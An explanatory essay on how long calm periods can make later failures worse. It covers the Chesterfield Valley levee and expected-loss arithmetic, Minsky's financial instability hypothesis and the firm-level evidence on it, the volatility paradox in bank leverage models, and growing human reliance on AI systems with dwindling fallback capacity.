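# Stability breeding instability: Minsky's hypothesis, the volatility paradox and reliance on AI

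## The claim that calm makes later failures worse

According to the idea that stability breeds instability, a long stretch without failures leads people to risk more and keep less in reserve, so the eventual failure does more harm than it would have done earlier. Economists use this idea to explain financial crises, geographers apply a version of it to floods, and foresters apply one to wildfires. It may also apply to AI, since people who work with a system that almost never fails have little reason to prepare for a failure.

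Chesterfield Valley, on the floodplain of the Missouri River in St. Louis County, is a plain example. In July 1993 the river broke through the levee there and filled the valley with more than eight feet of water, according to the text of a local marker in the Historical Marker Database. The valley then held 240 businesses, by the count of St. Louis Public Radio. The city set up a special tax district, which paid for a higher and wider levee, and developers moved in behind it. Wicai (2003), in *Chesterfield Celebrates Decade of Growth Post Flood*, reported more than seven million square feet of commercial property with the new levee not quite finished. By the middle of the 2010s the valley had more than 1,000 licensed businesses and nearly $800 million a year in retail sales, according to St. Louis Magazine's *How Chesterfield Valley went from underwater to under contract*. (Valmeyer, an Illinois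 farming town of 900 that the Mississippi submerged in the same flood, moved to the bluffs 400 feet above.)

Engineers built the old levee for a "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the new one for a 500-year flood, which has a 0.2% chance. The valley should therefore flood a fifth as often, but when it does, the water will reach about four times as many businesses.

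In the general pattern, failures become rare because someone raises a levee, steadies a market or improves a machine. People infer that the risk is low, or act as if it were, so they put more at stake and keep less in reserve. Because nothing goes wrong during the calm, nobody sees how far this has gone. When a failure does come, it does more harm than the same failure would have done at the start.

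Calm can make later failures worse without anyone making a mistake. Construction in Chesterfield restarted after the federal government recertified the levee, and a developer who knew that the annual chance of flooding was 0.2% might have built the same shops. But calm is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. A valley with a 1% chance of flooding each year has an 80% chance of staying dry for 22 years, while one with a 0.2% chance has a 96% chance. A resident who has seen 22 dry years has therefore learned very little about which of the two levees protects the valley.

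### Terms

A *calm period* is a time when the failures people watch for are rare or absent. *Exposure* is how much they would lose if such a failure happened now. A *safety margin*, or slack, is the spare capacity they keep for bad times, such as equity, cash, staff, skill or time. Exposure can grow while the margin stays the same, as when more shops open in a valley behind an unchanged levee. The margin can also shrink without any change in exposure, as when a hospital lets its reserve staff go but treats the same number of patients.

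In finance, *leverage*, which is assets divided by the owner's own capital, captures much of this. A fund that buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money has a leverage of 5, and a 20% fall in the shares wipes out its capital. If after some good years the fund borrows another $100 million to buy more shares, its leverage is 10 and a 10% fall is enough to wipe out its capital.

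The source of the shock also matters. *Exogenous risk* comes from shocks outside the system, such as rain in Montana, which doesn't depend on how many shops are built in Chesterfield. *Endogenous risk* comes from how the system's own members act and react. If many funds with a leverage of 10 have to sell after a small fall, their sales push prices down further and force the next fund to sell. Building behind a levee changes the harm a flood does but not the chance of heavy rain, while rising leverage can change both the harm a shock does and the chance of one. The American economist Hyman Minsky built his theory on this possibility.

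In a *common-mode failure*, one cause makes many users or systems fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 0.2% chance of ruin in a year, so an average of two are ruined each year. If the danger is kitchen fires, which start separately, a year with more than ten ruined shops is very rare. If the danger is a river flood that hits every shop, none are ruined in 499 years out of 500, and all 1,000 are ruined in the remaining year.

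*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a mathematical model of how firms split work between an AI system and an employee, distinguishes two easily confused properties of AI. *AI capability* is how good the system's output is when the system works, and *AI reliability* is how often it works as intended. The employee in the model supplies the *fallback capacity*, a term that covers all the people, skills, procedures and equipment that could do the work if the AI could not.

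Singh and colleagues measure AI capability and human skill on the same scale, the share of a standard workload completed correctly. As a made-up example, suppose the AI completes 0.7 of the workload and the employee alone would complete 0.6. An outage then reduces the completed share by 0.1. If a better AI completes 0.9, the same outage reduces it by 0.3, even though the employee's skill is unchanged. If that skill also slips to 0.4, the loss is 0.5. Higher capability therefore increases the loss from each outage even without any decline in skill, while higher reliability makes outages rarer. The paper's model assumes that a more advanced AI is both more capable and more reliable.

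### Three versions of the claim

People who say that calm makes later failures worse may mean different things, and evidence for a weak version of the claim does not establish a strong one.

The *rarer-but-worse claim* is that stabilising makes failures less frequent but each one more harmful. The *offset claim* is that people respond to stabilising by adding exposure, which cancels part of the benefit. The *backfire claim* is that the added exposure outweighs the benefit, so people lose more on average than they would have without stabilising.

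The rarer-but-worse claim can be true even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a town floods on average one year in ten. Nine out of ten floods are small and cost $0.5 million each, and the tenth costs $5.5 million, so the average is $1 million. A levee that stops only the small floods cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1% and raises the average cost to $5.5 million, even if no new houses are built. A historian comparing floods before and after the levee would find them rarer and worse, but would be wrong to conclude that the townspeople had grown careless. Establishing the offset claim requires knowing what the same flood would have cost if exposure had not changed, which is much harder to observe.

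### When expected loss rises

Arithmetic separates the offset claim from the backfire claim. Expected loss, the average loss per year over the long run, is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss when one happens. Let *p* and *L* stand for the probability and the loss before the stabilising, and *p′* and *L′* for the same quantities afterwards. Expected loss rises only if

*p′* × *L′* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *L′* / *L* > *p* / *p′*.

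For the expected loss to rise, the loss per failure has to grow by a larger factor than the probability shrinks. Suppose the yearly chance of failure falls from 10% to 1%, and a failure initially causes a loss of 1. The original expected loss is then 0.10 a year, and stabilising would reduce it by 0.09 if exposure did not change. The table gives the result when people add exposure.

| Loss per failure afterwards | Expected loss per year | Share of the saving cancelled |
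|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | none |
| 5 | 0.05 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 211% |

If each failure causes a loss of 5, the offset claim is true and the backfire claim is false, because failures are five times as harmful but expected loss has still halved. If each causes a loss of 20, expected loss has doubled and the backfire claim is true.

Chesterfield is surprisingly close to the break-even line. If the levee's rating is the chance of a flood, the expected number of flooded businesses was 2.4 a year in 1993 (1% of 240) and about 2.0 a year two decades later (0.2% of 1,000). Without the growth it would have dropped to about 0.5, so the growth cancelled roughly four-fifths of the benefit. If the average business there now has over 20% more to lose than in 1993, expected losses have risen despite the better protection. This calculation is very rough, because levees sometimes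 fail below their rated height, and some of those businesses would have opened in the valley, or on another floodplain, whatever the city did.

It also counts only the costs. The shops in the valley sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of goods a year, and a community could reasonably accept a higher expected flood loss in exchange for those sales. So even where the backfire claim is true, people may still have been right to raise the levee.

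Backfire is less likely when the original loss was already a large share of everything at stake. In the example of the firm and its AI system, the firm at first lost 0.1 of its workload in an outage. Even with a better model and an employee who had lost every relevant skill, it could lose at most 0.9, nine times as much. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures tenfold, so the improvement could not backfire in that firm through lost output alone. The harm would have to extend beyond the missing work, for instance if customers needed that work the same day or if many firms had outages at once.

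Expected loss is also a poor guide for anyone who cannot survive a large loss. Suppose a company has a reserve of 4, which it tops up every year. If failures have a 10% yearly chance and cost 1, the reserve covers them. If they have a 1% yearly chance and cost 5, the expected loss is halved, but the first failure bankrupts the company, and the chance of that happening within thirty years rises from zero to 26%. An insurer can go by the average because its losses are spread over thousands of unrelated customers, but a single town, or a country whose banks and hospitals all depend on one supplier, has no such spread. The town and the country therefore have reason to care about the rarer-but-worse claim even if the backfire claim is false.

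### Reliance on AI in late 2026

Most figures on the use of AI come from the companies that sell it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July that it had passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December it was reporting over 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who paid, up from 900 million weekly users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The true number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Even with a generous allowance for duplicates, hundreds of millions of people use one company's service every week,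 and an outage could affect many of them at once.

Software companies have published the most specific numbers on how much work AI does. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gave a figure of over 90% for September 2026 in the filing for its stock market listing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

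The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic believes this overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. One employee reported that they hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

Anthropic and Google develop AI, so their numbers are probably higher than other companies'. Nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole. EconoTimes cites a Sonar survey in which technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. These percentages also don't measure how exposed a company is to an outage. A company whose engineers could go back to writing code by hand, only more slowly, has much less to lose than one whose engineers could not, though both might report that AI writes 90%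 of their code.

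## Minsky's financial instability hypothesis

Minsky's theory concerns how large firms' promised payments are relative to the income they will have to pay them from. This exposure is easier to measure than reliance on software. In *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy*, Minsky (1986) argued that the normal working of a capitalist economy produces fragile finance, even without an outside shock, a foolish policy or irrational exuberance. He later condensed the theory into eight pages in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992).

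A firm that borrows to build a factory commits itself to paying fixed sums on fixed dates, out of profits it can only guess at. Following the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, Minsky held that those profits depend on what other firms spend. In the simplest version, the profits of all firms together equal their total investment. When the government is included, they equal investment plus the government's deficit. So firms can pay their existing debts only if other firms are investing now, and those firms invest because they and their bankers expect more investment in the future.

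### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by comparing their cash income with the payments they owe. A *hedge* borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income. A *speculative* borrower can pay the interest but not all the principal, so it has to roll over part of its debt by borrowing again. A *Ponzi* borrower can't pay even the interest out of income, and has to borrow more or sell assets. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid early investors with later investors' money, but a Ponzi borrower isn't necessarily committing fraud. For example, a developer with a half-built office tower owes interest but has no tenants yet.

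Suppose a firm owes 100 at a variable interest rate of 8% and has to repay 10 of the principal each year. This year it must pay 18, of which 8 is interest and 10 is principal.

| Income | Kind of finance | New borrowing needed | Debt at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | hedge | 0 | 90 |
| 12 | speculative | 6 | 96 |
| 6 | Ponzi | 12 | 102 |

With an income of 12, the firm can still reduce its debt, but only if someone lends it 6. With an income of 6, its debt grows every year.

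Now suppose the interest rate rises to 13%, and the firm owes 13 in interest. If its income is 12, it can no longer cover the interest and becomes a Ponzi unit, although its business has not changed. If its income is 20, it can cover the interest but not the full 23 it owes, so it changes from a hedge unit to a speculative one.

In his 1992 paper, Minsky explains that speculative units have to roll over their debts, then immediately calls governments with floating debts, corporations that issue short-term commercial paper, and banks "typically hedge units". He almost certainly meant speculative units, since all of them borrow for short periods and renew their debts. *An empirical analysis of Minsky regimes in the US economy* (Davis, de Souza and Hernandez, 2017) points out that a commercial bank cannot by definition be a hedge unit, because it relies on demand deposits.

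Minsky's two "theorems" are about the mixture of these units in an economy. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. It tends to return to equilibrium when hedge finance dominates, and the more speculative and Ponzi finance it contains, the more likely it is to amplify any disturbance. The second is that long prosperity moves an economy from stable regimes to unstable ones. Minsky proves neither, so both are better called hypotheses.

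### Why prosperity thins the margins

The drift toward thinner safety margins begins when borrowers repay their loans. Suppose a bank lends only to firms whose income is twice what they owe each year, and after ten good years none has defaulted. A loan officer looking at that record may well conclude that one and a half times would have been enough, and a cautious borrower may regret not building another factory. In a 1967 passage quoted in Tymoigne's *The Minskyan System, Part I* (2006), Minsky wrote that a run of successes quickly affects estimates of risk, because people learn from the past and have short horizons. The thinner margin then seems safe, partly because the lending itself improves the repayment record. Firms that can borrow more also invest more, and their investment raises other firms' profits, which helps those firms repay.

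Competition makes it hard for a bank to stay cautious when its rivals take more risk. Albert Wojnilower, a Wall Street economist whom Tymoigne also quotes, recalled that commercial banks in the 1960s often asked him how far they could prudently go in breaching the old standards of liquidity and capital. He always told them to stick with the majority. A bank that went further than the others risked punishment from the Federal Reserve, and one that lagged lost market share, but the authorities could not punish the majority without hurting the whole economy.

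Bankers also profit by inventing new kinds of debt. Minsky called them "merchants of debt" who, like other entrepreneurs, seek profit through innovation. According to Tymoigne, giant banks and companies try a new instrument first, and the rest of the economy copies it. Financial innovation has no natural limit, because one promise to pay can always be based on another. With each added layer, more firms' income depends on the solvency of borrowers they don't control.

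Minsky thought that government support had made a collapse in profits like that of 1929 to 1933 much less likely. But when this support softens a crash, it also rewards the risk-taking that caused the boom, according to *Minsky Crisis*, a short summary from the Levy Economics Institute, where he spent his last years. Another boom then builds, and over time the crises become more frequent and more severe.

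That statement is much stronger than either theorem but still weaker than the backfire claim. An economy with worsening crises might lose less than it would without any rescues, and Minsky himself wanted governments to run large deficits in a slump.

### How forced selling ends the boom

In the 1992 paper, the trigger is tight money during an inflationary boom. The central bank raises interest rates, and the firm with an income of 12 now owes 13 in interest. Its assets also lose value. If buyers expect the assets to earn 12 a year forever, they will pay 150 for them at an interest rate of 8% but only 92 at 13%. The firm has debts of 100, so its net worth falls from 50 to below zero, and few lenders will lend it the money to cover the interest shortfall.

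The firm therefore has to sell assets, and so does every other firm in the same position. This starts the spiral of forced sales that The Economist describes in *Minsky's moment* (2016). Firms that are short of cash also cut their investment, which by Kalecki's equation lowers the profits of firms in general, including some that had borrowed very little.

Minsky was less clear about who raises the interest rates that end the boom. Stockhammer (2025), in *Two types of Minsky cycles*, notes that Minsky sometimes pointed to central banks reacting to inflation and sometimes to commercial banks worried about their customers' debts. The theory requires private finance to end its own boom, which happens if commercial banks raise rates. If central banks raise them instead, a critic can say that policy caused the crash. The best reply is that the same rise would do far less damage in an economy of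 hedge units, where a firm with an income of 30 would still make its payments of 23.

### Debt and profits, not mood alone

In the popular version of the theory, bankers forget the last crash, become euphoric and lend to anyone. Tymoigne lists Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, among the economists who also took Minsky to rely on irrational behavior and euphoria.

Minsky wrote about euphoria but thought it was short-lived, so it cannot explain margins of safety that shrink over many years. Tymoigne argues that the theory needs only a mismatch in timing and a convention that loosens over time. A factory takes years to build and pay for itself, while the loans behind it usually fall due sooner, so even a cautious firm has to keep refinancing. If the customary margin shrinks a little each year that loans are repaid, firms become fragile even though everyone is following what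 is considered good practice.

### A model with rational bankers

Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2011), in *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle*, built a model in which prosperity makes finance more fragile even though bankers and creditors draw the correct conclusions from what they see. (The journal version is *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis* (2015).)

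In each period of the model, the economy has a good outcome or a bad one. The chance of a good outcome never changes, but nobody knows whether it is 0.898 or 0.286. At the start everyone is 88% confident in the higher figure, so they estimate the chance of a good outcome at 0.82. They update this estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A good first outcome raises the estimate to 0.87, and a bad one lowers it to 0.59.

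Banks choose between two projects. For each unit invested, the safer project pays 1.37 after a good outcome and 0.78 after a bad one, and the riskier project pays 1.89 or 0.19. The banks invest borrowed money along with their own. They can default on part of the debt, but they incur a penalty if they do. Creditors know which projects the banks have chosen and set the interest rate so that they break even on average.

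At the start, the banks put nothing into the riskier project. After one good outcome, they put 65% of their funds into it and increase their borrowing by 177%. The interest rate they pay falls by about a tenth, even though lending to them is now riskier, because the creditors have also become more optimistic. If a bad outcome comes next, the banks default on 64% of what they owe. If there are two bad outcomes in a row, they default on only 24% the second time.

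In the same figures, expected losses on the loans more than double after the good outcome, even by the optimists' own probabilities. The estimated chance of a bad outcome falls from 0.18 to 0.13, a factor of 1.4, but the unpaid debt when one happens rises from 2.35 to 8.02 in the model's units, a factor of 3.4. The true chance of a bad outcome is the same as before.

Bhattacharya and colleagues chose the model's inputs to give realistic interest rates and defaults, and the results are sensitive to them. When they raised the higher of the two probabilities by 1%, default after a good outcome followed by a bad one rose from 64% to 72%. They left out forced selling, which would make the crash worse. A simple cap on borrowing increases losses in the model, because banks move their own money into the riskier project.

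More importantly for Minsky's hypothesis, the model can explain one build-up, as people go from doubt to confidence, but not why build-ups keep happening. Each further success raises a rational learner's estimate by less. A second good outcome would raise the estimate only to about 0.89, and no run of successes could take it above 0.898.

### Why lenders do not learn from past crises

Lenders who can learn from ten good years should also be able to learn from 1929, but that lesson may lose weight as calm years accumulate. Vercelli (2009), in *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans*, quotes the economist Robert Lucas, who admitted in 1981 that existing theory could not explain the Great Depression and suggested that the Depression might be succumbing to the law of large numbers. Vercelli compares this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every morning until the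 morning he wrings its neck. Like the dry years in Chesterfield, the feedings are almost no evidence about whether disaster will eventually come.

Lenders may also learn too narrow a lesson from a crash. They avoid the instrument that failed and buy a new one, which has no crash on its record because it did not exist at the time.

The more convincing replies don't assume that anyone forgets or misreads anything. Wojnilower's clients knew the old standards and wanted to know how far they could safely breach them. A banker who expects a rescue because the authorities have rescued other banks has learned correctly from the past. Bhattacharya and colleagues formalize the point about competition. In their model, banks that care about outperforming their rivals switch to the riskier project after fewer good outcomes, although the effect was small in their simulations.

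These replies make the theory less general. The drift towards thin margins should be weaker where lenders bear their own losses and cannot easily lose customers to bolder rivals. Comparing countries or periods could test this.

### A hypothesis without a timescale

Minsky did not specify how long the drift takes, so a believer can treat every calm period as the build-up to a crisis and every crisis as confirmation. In its general form, the hypothesis therefore can't be falsified. According to Vercelli, the economist James Tobin and others accused Minsky of "implicit theorizing", meaning that he never spelled out his assumptions or what followed from them. Vercelli takes the criticism seriously but replies that economists took almost two centuries to state Adam Smith's invisible hand fully in mathematical terms. That is a reason to keep working on Minsky's idea, but it isn't evidence that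 he was right.

Minsky's followers disagree about the timescale. Some expect individual firms to pass from hedge to speculative to Ponzi finance within a cycle of a few years. Others expect "long waves", in which norms about acceptable debt change over several decades. Davis and colleagues find support for both readings in Minsky's work. Both versions are falsifiable, though the general hypothesis may not be.

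Stockhammer sets out what a full test would need. Take two quantities, investment and business debt, each of which affects how fast both of them grow. Such a system produces cycles on its own, without outside shocks, only if

(*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc* < 0,

where *b* is the effect of debt on the growth of investment, *c* is the effect of investment on the growth of debt, and *a* and *d* are the effects of investment and debt on their own growth. A square is never negative, so *b* and *c* must have opposite signs. In Minsky's case, investment has to push debt up and debt has to pull investment down. Economists have often documented that debt pulls investment down, but Stockhammer counts only a handful of studies that test both halves. One of them, by Stockhammer and colleagues in 2019, found such cycles in some advanced economies.

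Kalecki's equation poses a problem for the claim that investment pushes debt up. If all firms invest more, their total profits rise too, so as a group they may be able to pay for the investment without becoming more indebted, as the economists Marc Lavoie and Mario Seccareccia pointed out in 2001. Stockhammer accepts that business debt ratios will rise in a boom only if households save a larger part of their additional income. This seems merely to narrow the theory, since people also borrow to buy existing houses and shares, which adds to debt without adding to investment.

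### What firms' accounts show

Davis and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply Minsky's three categories directly to the accounts of individual firms. They classified listed nonfinancial American companies for each year from 1970 to 2014 by comparing each company's cash from its operations with the interest and principal it owed.

The share of Ponzi firms rose from 10.8% in 1970 to 31.6% in 2014, with nearly all of the increase in the 1980s and 1990s. At first sight this looks like the drift Minsky predicted. The share rose in most industries, so the growth of technology companies does not explain the increase.

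On closer inspection, the increase in the Ponzi share fits Minsky's hypothesis much less well. It was concentrated among small companies. In the smallest quarter of firms the Ponzi share rose from 21% to 74%, while in the largest quarter it had no clear trend. Ponzi firms never held more than a tenth of all assets. Few of the small firms had moved from sound to unsound finance. In the early 1970s, half of the small firms that became Ponzi had been speculative the year before. By 2010–2014 less than a quarter had been, and 71% had no classification for the previous year, often because they had only just entered the data.

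Most of these small firms were classified as Ponzi because they were losing money, not because they owed a lot. Davis and colleagues classify a company whose operations lose cash as a Ponzi unit even if it has almost no debt. Many such companies rely on money from shareholders, which they never have to repay. But Minsky wrote that the more a unit relies on equity, the more likely it is to be a hedge unit. The rise in the Ponzi share is therefore better evidence that stock markets have become more willing to fund losses than that firms have taken on dangerous debts.

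The timing also counts against the short version of the theory. A fall in economic growth of one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, raised the probability that a firm was Ponzi by 0.6 to 1 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 17.5%. Davis and colleagues also looked at firms after seven years of fast growth, which comes closest to testing whether prosperity breeds fragility. These firms were more likely to be Ponzi, but only by about 0.65 percentage points for a typical-sized difference in growth. After an adjustment for firm size, the effect fell to 0.11 points and was no longer statistically significant. In a variant of the test, it remained significant after the same adjustment but was still small.

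Davis (2025), in *The evolution of Minsky regimes in the U.S. nonfinancial corporate sector*, extended the classification to 2024 and also concluded that individual firms do not cycle through the three categories, and that the change has been in which firms have access to equity finance. She describes this as a long wave of increasingly fragile finance. The data cover only about half a century and contain one rise followed by a plateau, so they cannot show whether the wave is part of a cycle.

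The accounts also show no sign of a "Minsky moment" in 2008, the crisis that made him famous. This is weaker evidence against his hypothesis than it seems, because the trouble in 2008 was mainly in housing and banking, and Davis and colleagues excluded households and financial firms. They add that the Federal Reserve bought commercial paper during the crisis, which may have saved large speculative firms that could not otherwise have rolled over their debts.

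Stockhammer doubts that Minsky's original mechanism applies to housing. A factory earns income that can repay a loan, but a family's own home does not, so a family that borrows heavily is often counting on the price to rise. In his reading of the evidence, house prices drive the household cycle because some buyers expect recent increases to continue, and their purchases push prices up further. When prices fall, debt spreads the damage to the rest of the economy. Expectations therefore matter more in the housing version of the theory than in Minsky's version for firms.

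## The volatility paradox in finance

In Minsky's theory, safety margins shrink as good years accumulate. Economists have since described a more direct route to instability, in which smaller price movements alone lead banks to borrow more. *Volatility* is the typical size of an asset's price changes over some period, usually measured by their standard deviation. According to the *volatility paradox*, low volatility encourages so much leverage that the financial system stays dangerous or becomes more so. The term comes from a model in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014), but the mechanism is easiest to see in a single bank.

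### A bank with a risk limit

Suppose a bank must hold capital of at least 2.5 × measured volatility × assets. Its leverage can then be at most 1 / (2.5 × volatility), which is 10 when volatility is 4% and 20 when it is 2%. The bank has capital of 10 and borrows as much as it can.

| | Volatility of 4% | Volatility of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 200 |
| Debt | 90 | 190 |
| Loss if prices fall 5% | 5 | 10 |
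| Capital left | 5 | 0 |

The same fall in prices costs the bank half its capital in the first case and all of it in the second.

The bank can get into trouble without any such fall. If measured volatility returns to 4%, a bank with assets of 200 is over its limit and has to sell half of them. If prices have also dropped by 1%, its assets are worth 198 and its capital is down to 8. That capital allows assets of only 80, so the bank has to sell 118. Other banks with the same rule have to sell at the same time, and the resulting price falls raise measured volatility again.

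The rule is reasonable because it makes the bank hold enough capital to survive a fall of 2.5 standard deviations, whatever the standard deviation is. If price changes follow a bell curve and the 2% figure is right, the bank has about a 0.6% chance of losing all its capital in a given period, the same as when it had half the leverage and volatility was twice as high. Because the bank has grown, the lower volatility has not reduced its chance of failure, and it now owes more than twice as much if it fails. If true volatility is still 4%, the chance of losing all its capital is about 11%.

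Adrian and Boyarchenko (2014), in *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability*, put a similar rule, also with a figure of 2.5, into a model of a whole economy. They think the rule describes real practice fairly well, since big banks allocate capital to their traders according to measured risk. In 2004, American investment banks also adopted international capital rules based on the same idea.

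### How banks' leverage has moved

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested whether banks behave as if they kept their capital equal to their *value-at-risk*, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, for example 1% of the time. Under this rule, a bank's leverage should double whenever the value-at-risk of each dollar of its assets halves.

Adrian and Shin found that the five big Wall Street investment banks had higher leverage when measured risk was lower, but the response was less than half as strong as the rule implies. They estimated that when measured risk halved, leverage was about 30% to 40% higher. In the example above, leverage would rise from 10 to 13 or 14, and a 5% fall in prices would cost the bank about two-thirds of its capital. The bank would survive, but with a much thinner margin than before.

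The evidence is stronger for the rush to sell than for the build-up. Adrian and Shin also followed eight large banks and securities firms through the financial crisis. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the firms' average leverage fell by more than five times its usual pre-crisis variation, while the ratio of value-at-risk to capital barely changed. From late 2007 to the end of 2009, leverage and measured risk moved almost one for one in opposite directions, as the rule predicts.

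Value-at-risk also lagged behind market volatility. The volatility implied by option prices peaked in December 2008, but the firms' value-at-risk per dollar of assets did not peak until June 2009, because they calculated it from a window of past data. The same lag would keep a bank's limit loose for some time after a calm period ended.

All of this concerns *book* leverage, which uses the value of capital in a firm's accounts. Market leverage, which uses the firm's stock market value instead, moves the other way and is highest in downturns, when share prices are low. Adrian and Shin prefer book leverage because they want to explain how much banks lend. In *On the Scale of Financial Intermediaries*, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Shin (2019) likewise conclude that market leverage mostly reflects swings in valuation. They also find a structural break in 2008, after which banks and securities dealers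 grew more slowly, so the older pattern may be a poor guide to banks today.

### Experts and households

In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, no regulator or risk manager imposes a limit. The economy contains *experts*, who represent banks and entrepreneurs together, and *households*. Both can own productive capital such as factories, but experts produce more with it. In the paper's main example, an expert produces 0.11 a year from each unit of capital and a household produces 0.07.

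Experts would therefore like to own all the capital, but they don't have enough money. They can't raise it by selling shares, because outsiders are assumed to trust them only if they bear the losses themselves. So they borrow from households, at 5% interest in the example. Experts also discount the future at 6% a year, so they would rather spend their profits than leave them in the business. They keep a cushion of their own wealth only because they fear a crisis, and they start paying themselves once the cushion seems large enough.

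That point is the economy's normal state, and volatility is low there. When experts suffer a small loss, they pay themselves less for a while instead of selling capital. The price of capital therefore does not change in response to the loss, and endogenous risk is zero.

After a run of losses, experts have already stopped paying themselves and can reduce their risk only by selling capital to households. Households get less out of it, so they will buy only at a lower price. The lower price reduces the wealth of all experts, including those who haven't sold, so some of them sell too. Others hold cash because they expect to buy more cheaply later. Nobody knows how far the price will fall. Capital would be worth 1.2 if experts could always hold all of it, and 0.8 if households had to hold it forever.

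The amplification follows a simple formula. Suppose that a 1% loss of capital makes experts retreat enough to lower its price by a further φ%. This second loss has the same effect in proportion, and so on, so the total loss is

1 + φ + φ² + … = 1 / (1 − φ) percent.

In the normal state, φ is zero. When exogenous risk is 10%, φ peaks at about 0.4, which turns a 1% loss into a loss of about 1.7%. If φ were 0.9, the same 1% loss would become 10%.

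Volatility peaks around the point where experts start selling capital to households. If the economy sinks much further, prices become stable again, because households own almost all the capital and its price is already near its minimum. Experts then have so little wealth that they take a long time to buy the capital back. The economy therefore spends most of its time either near its normal state or in a deep slump, and passes quickly through the volatile region in between.

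### Two meanings of the paradox

The phrase "volatility paradox" has two meanings. Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2011, 2012), in drafts of the article that made the phrase famous, used it for the claim that low exogenous risk leads experts to take on more leverage, which makes the system more prone to spikes in volatility. The abstract of the 2014 version uses it to mean that endogenous risk persists in a crisis even when exogenous risk is very low, but the introduction and conclusion keep the older meaning.

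These claims have different implications for making an economy safer. If endogenous risk merely persists, smaller shocks will not end crises but may still do a lot of good. If lower risk makes the spikes worse or more frequent, smaller shocks could do more harm than good, which is the backfire claim.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov calculated what happens in their example as exogenous risk falls from 10% to 0.1%. The table's leverage and total volatility columns follow from their figures by simple arithmetic, and the times are in years if the interest rates are annual.

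| Exogenous risk | Leverage in the normal state | Highest endogenous risk | Highest total volatility | Average time until experts start selling | Share of time households hold some capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 6.64% | 16.6% | 24.2 | 14.2% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 6.69% | 11.7% | 31.8 | 6.8% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 6.51% | 7.5% | 26.4 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 6.33% | 6.4% | 3.1 | 3.1% |

The results clearly support the persistence claim, since the highest endogenous risk hardly changes when the shocks become a hundred times smaller. If total volatility at its worst had shrunk in proportion to the shocks, it would be below 0.2% in the last row, but it is 6.4%. Amplification accounts for the difference. With exogenous risk of 0.1%, φ reaches about 0.98, so the economy can multiply a small loss more than sixty times.

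The claim about worse spikes has much less support. As exogenous risk falls, leverage rises from about 2 to 10, but the highest endogenous risk rises only from 6.64% to 6.69% before falling again, and total volatility at its worst drops by more than half. Households, who use capital badly, hold some of it 14% of the time in the riskiest economy and 3% of the time in the safest. The only outcome that gets worse is the time until experts start selling and a crisis begins. That time lengthens at first and becomes shorter only when exogenous risk is very low, when it averages about three years. These crises are presumably short, since the economy spends no more of its time in crisis.

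Lower exogenous risk makes volatility spikes more extreme for experts' wealth, but not for prices. In a very deep crisis, the volatility of the experts' share of total wealth is approximately 0.05 divided by exogenous risk, which gives 50% a year when exogenous risk is 10% and 500% when it is 1%. The 2011 draft illustrated the paradox with this kind of volatility. Citing the model as evidence that calm makes markets more volatile goes beyond what the model shows.

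The older meaning is still in use. For Adrian and Boyarchenko, the paradox is that leverage builds up when volatility is low and increases the risk of a later crisis. But they changed what "volatility" refers to. Brunnermeier and Sannikov compare economies with smaller and larger exogenous shocks. In Adrian and Boyarchenko's model, the exogenous shocks are always the same size, and "volatility" refers to the volatility of market returns, which changes over time. When it is low, the rule that limits banks' borrowing lets them borrow more, and their chance of failing within six months rises. Low volatility is therefore a warning sign in the model, but an imperfect one, because banks sometimes fail at low leverage and sometimes survive for years at high leverage.

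### No mistake needed

The experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model know how large the shocks are, how far prices could fall and how leveraged everyone else is, and they never forget a crash or mistake luck for safety. Unlike the rational bankers in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, they don't have to learn the odds. They still choose thin safety margins when risk is low, because a thicker margin would mean keeping profits they would rather spend.

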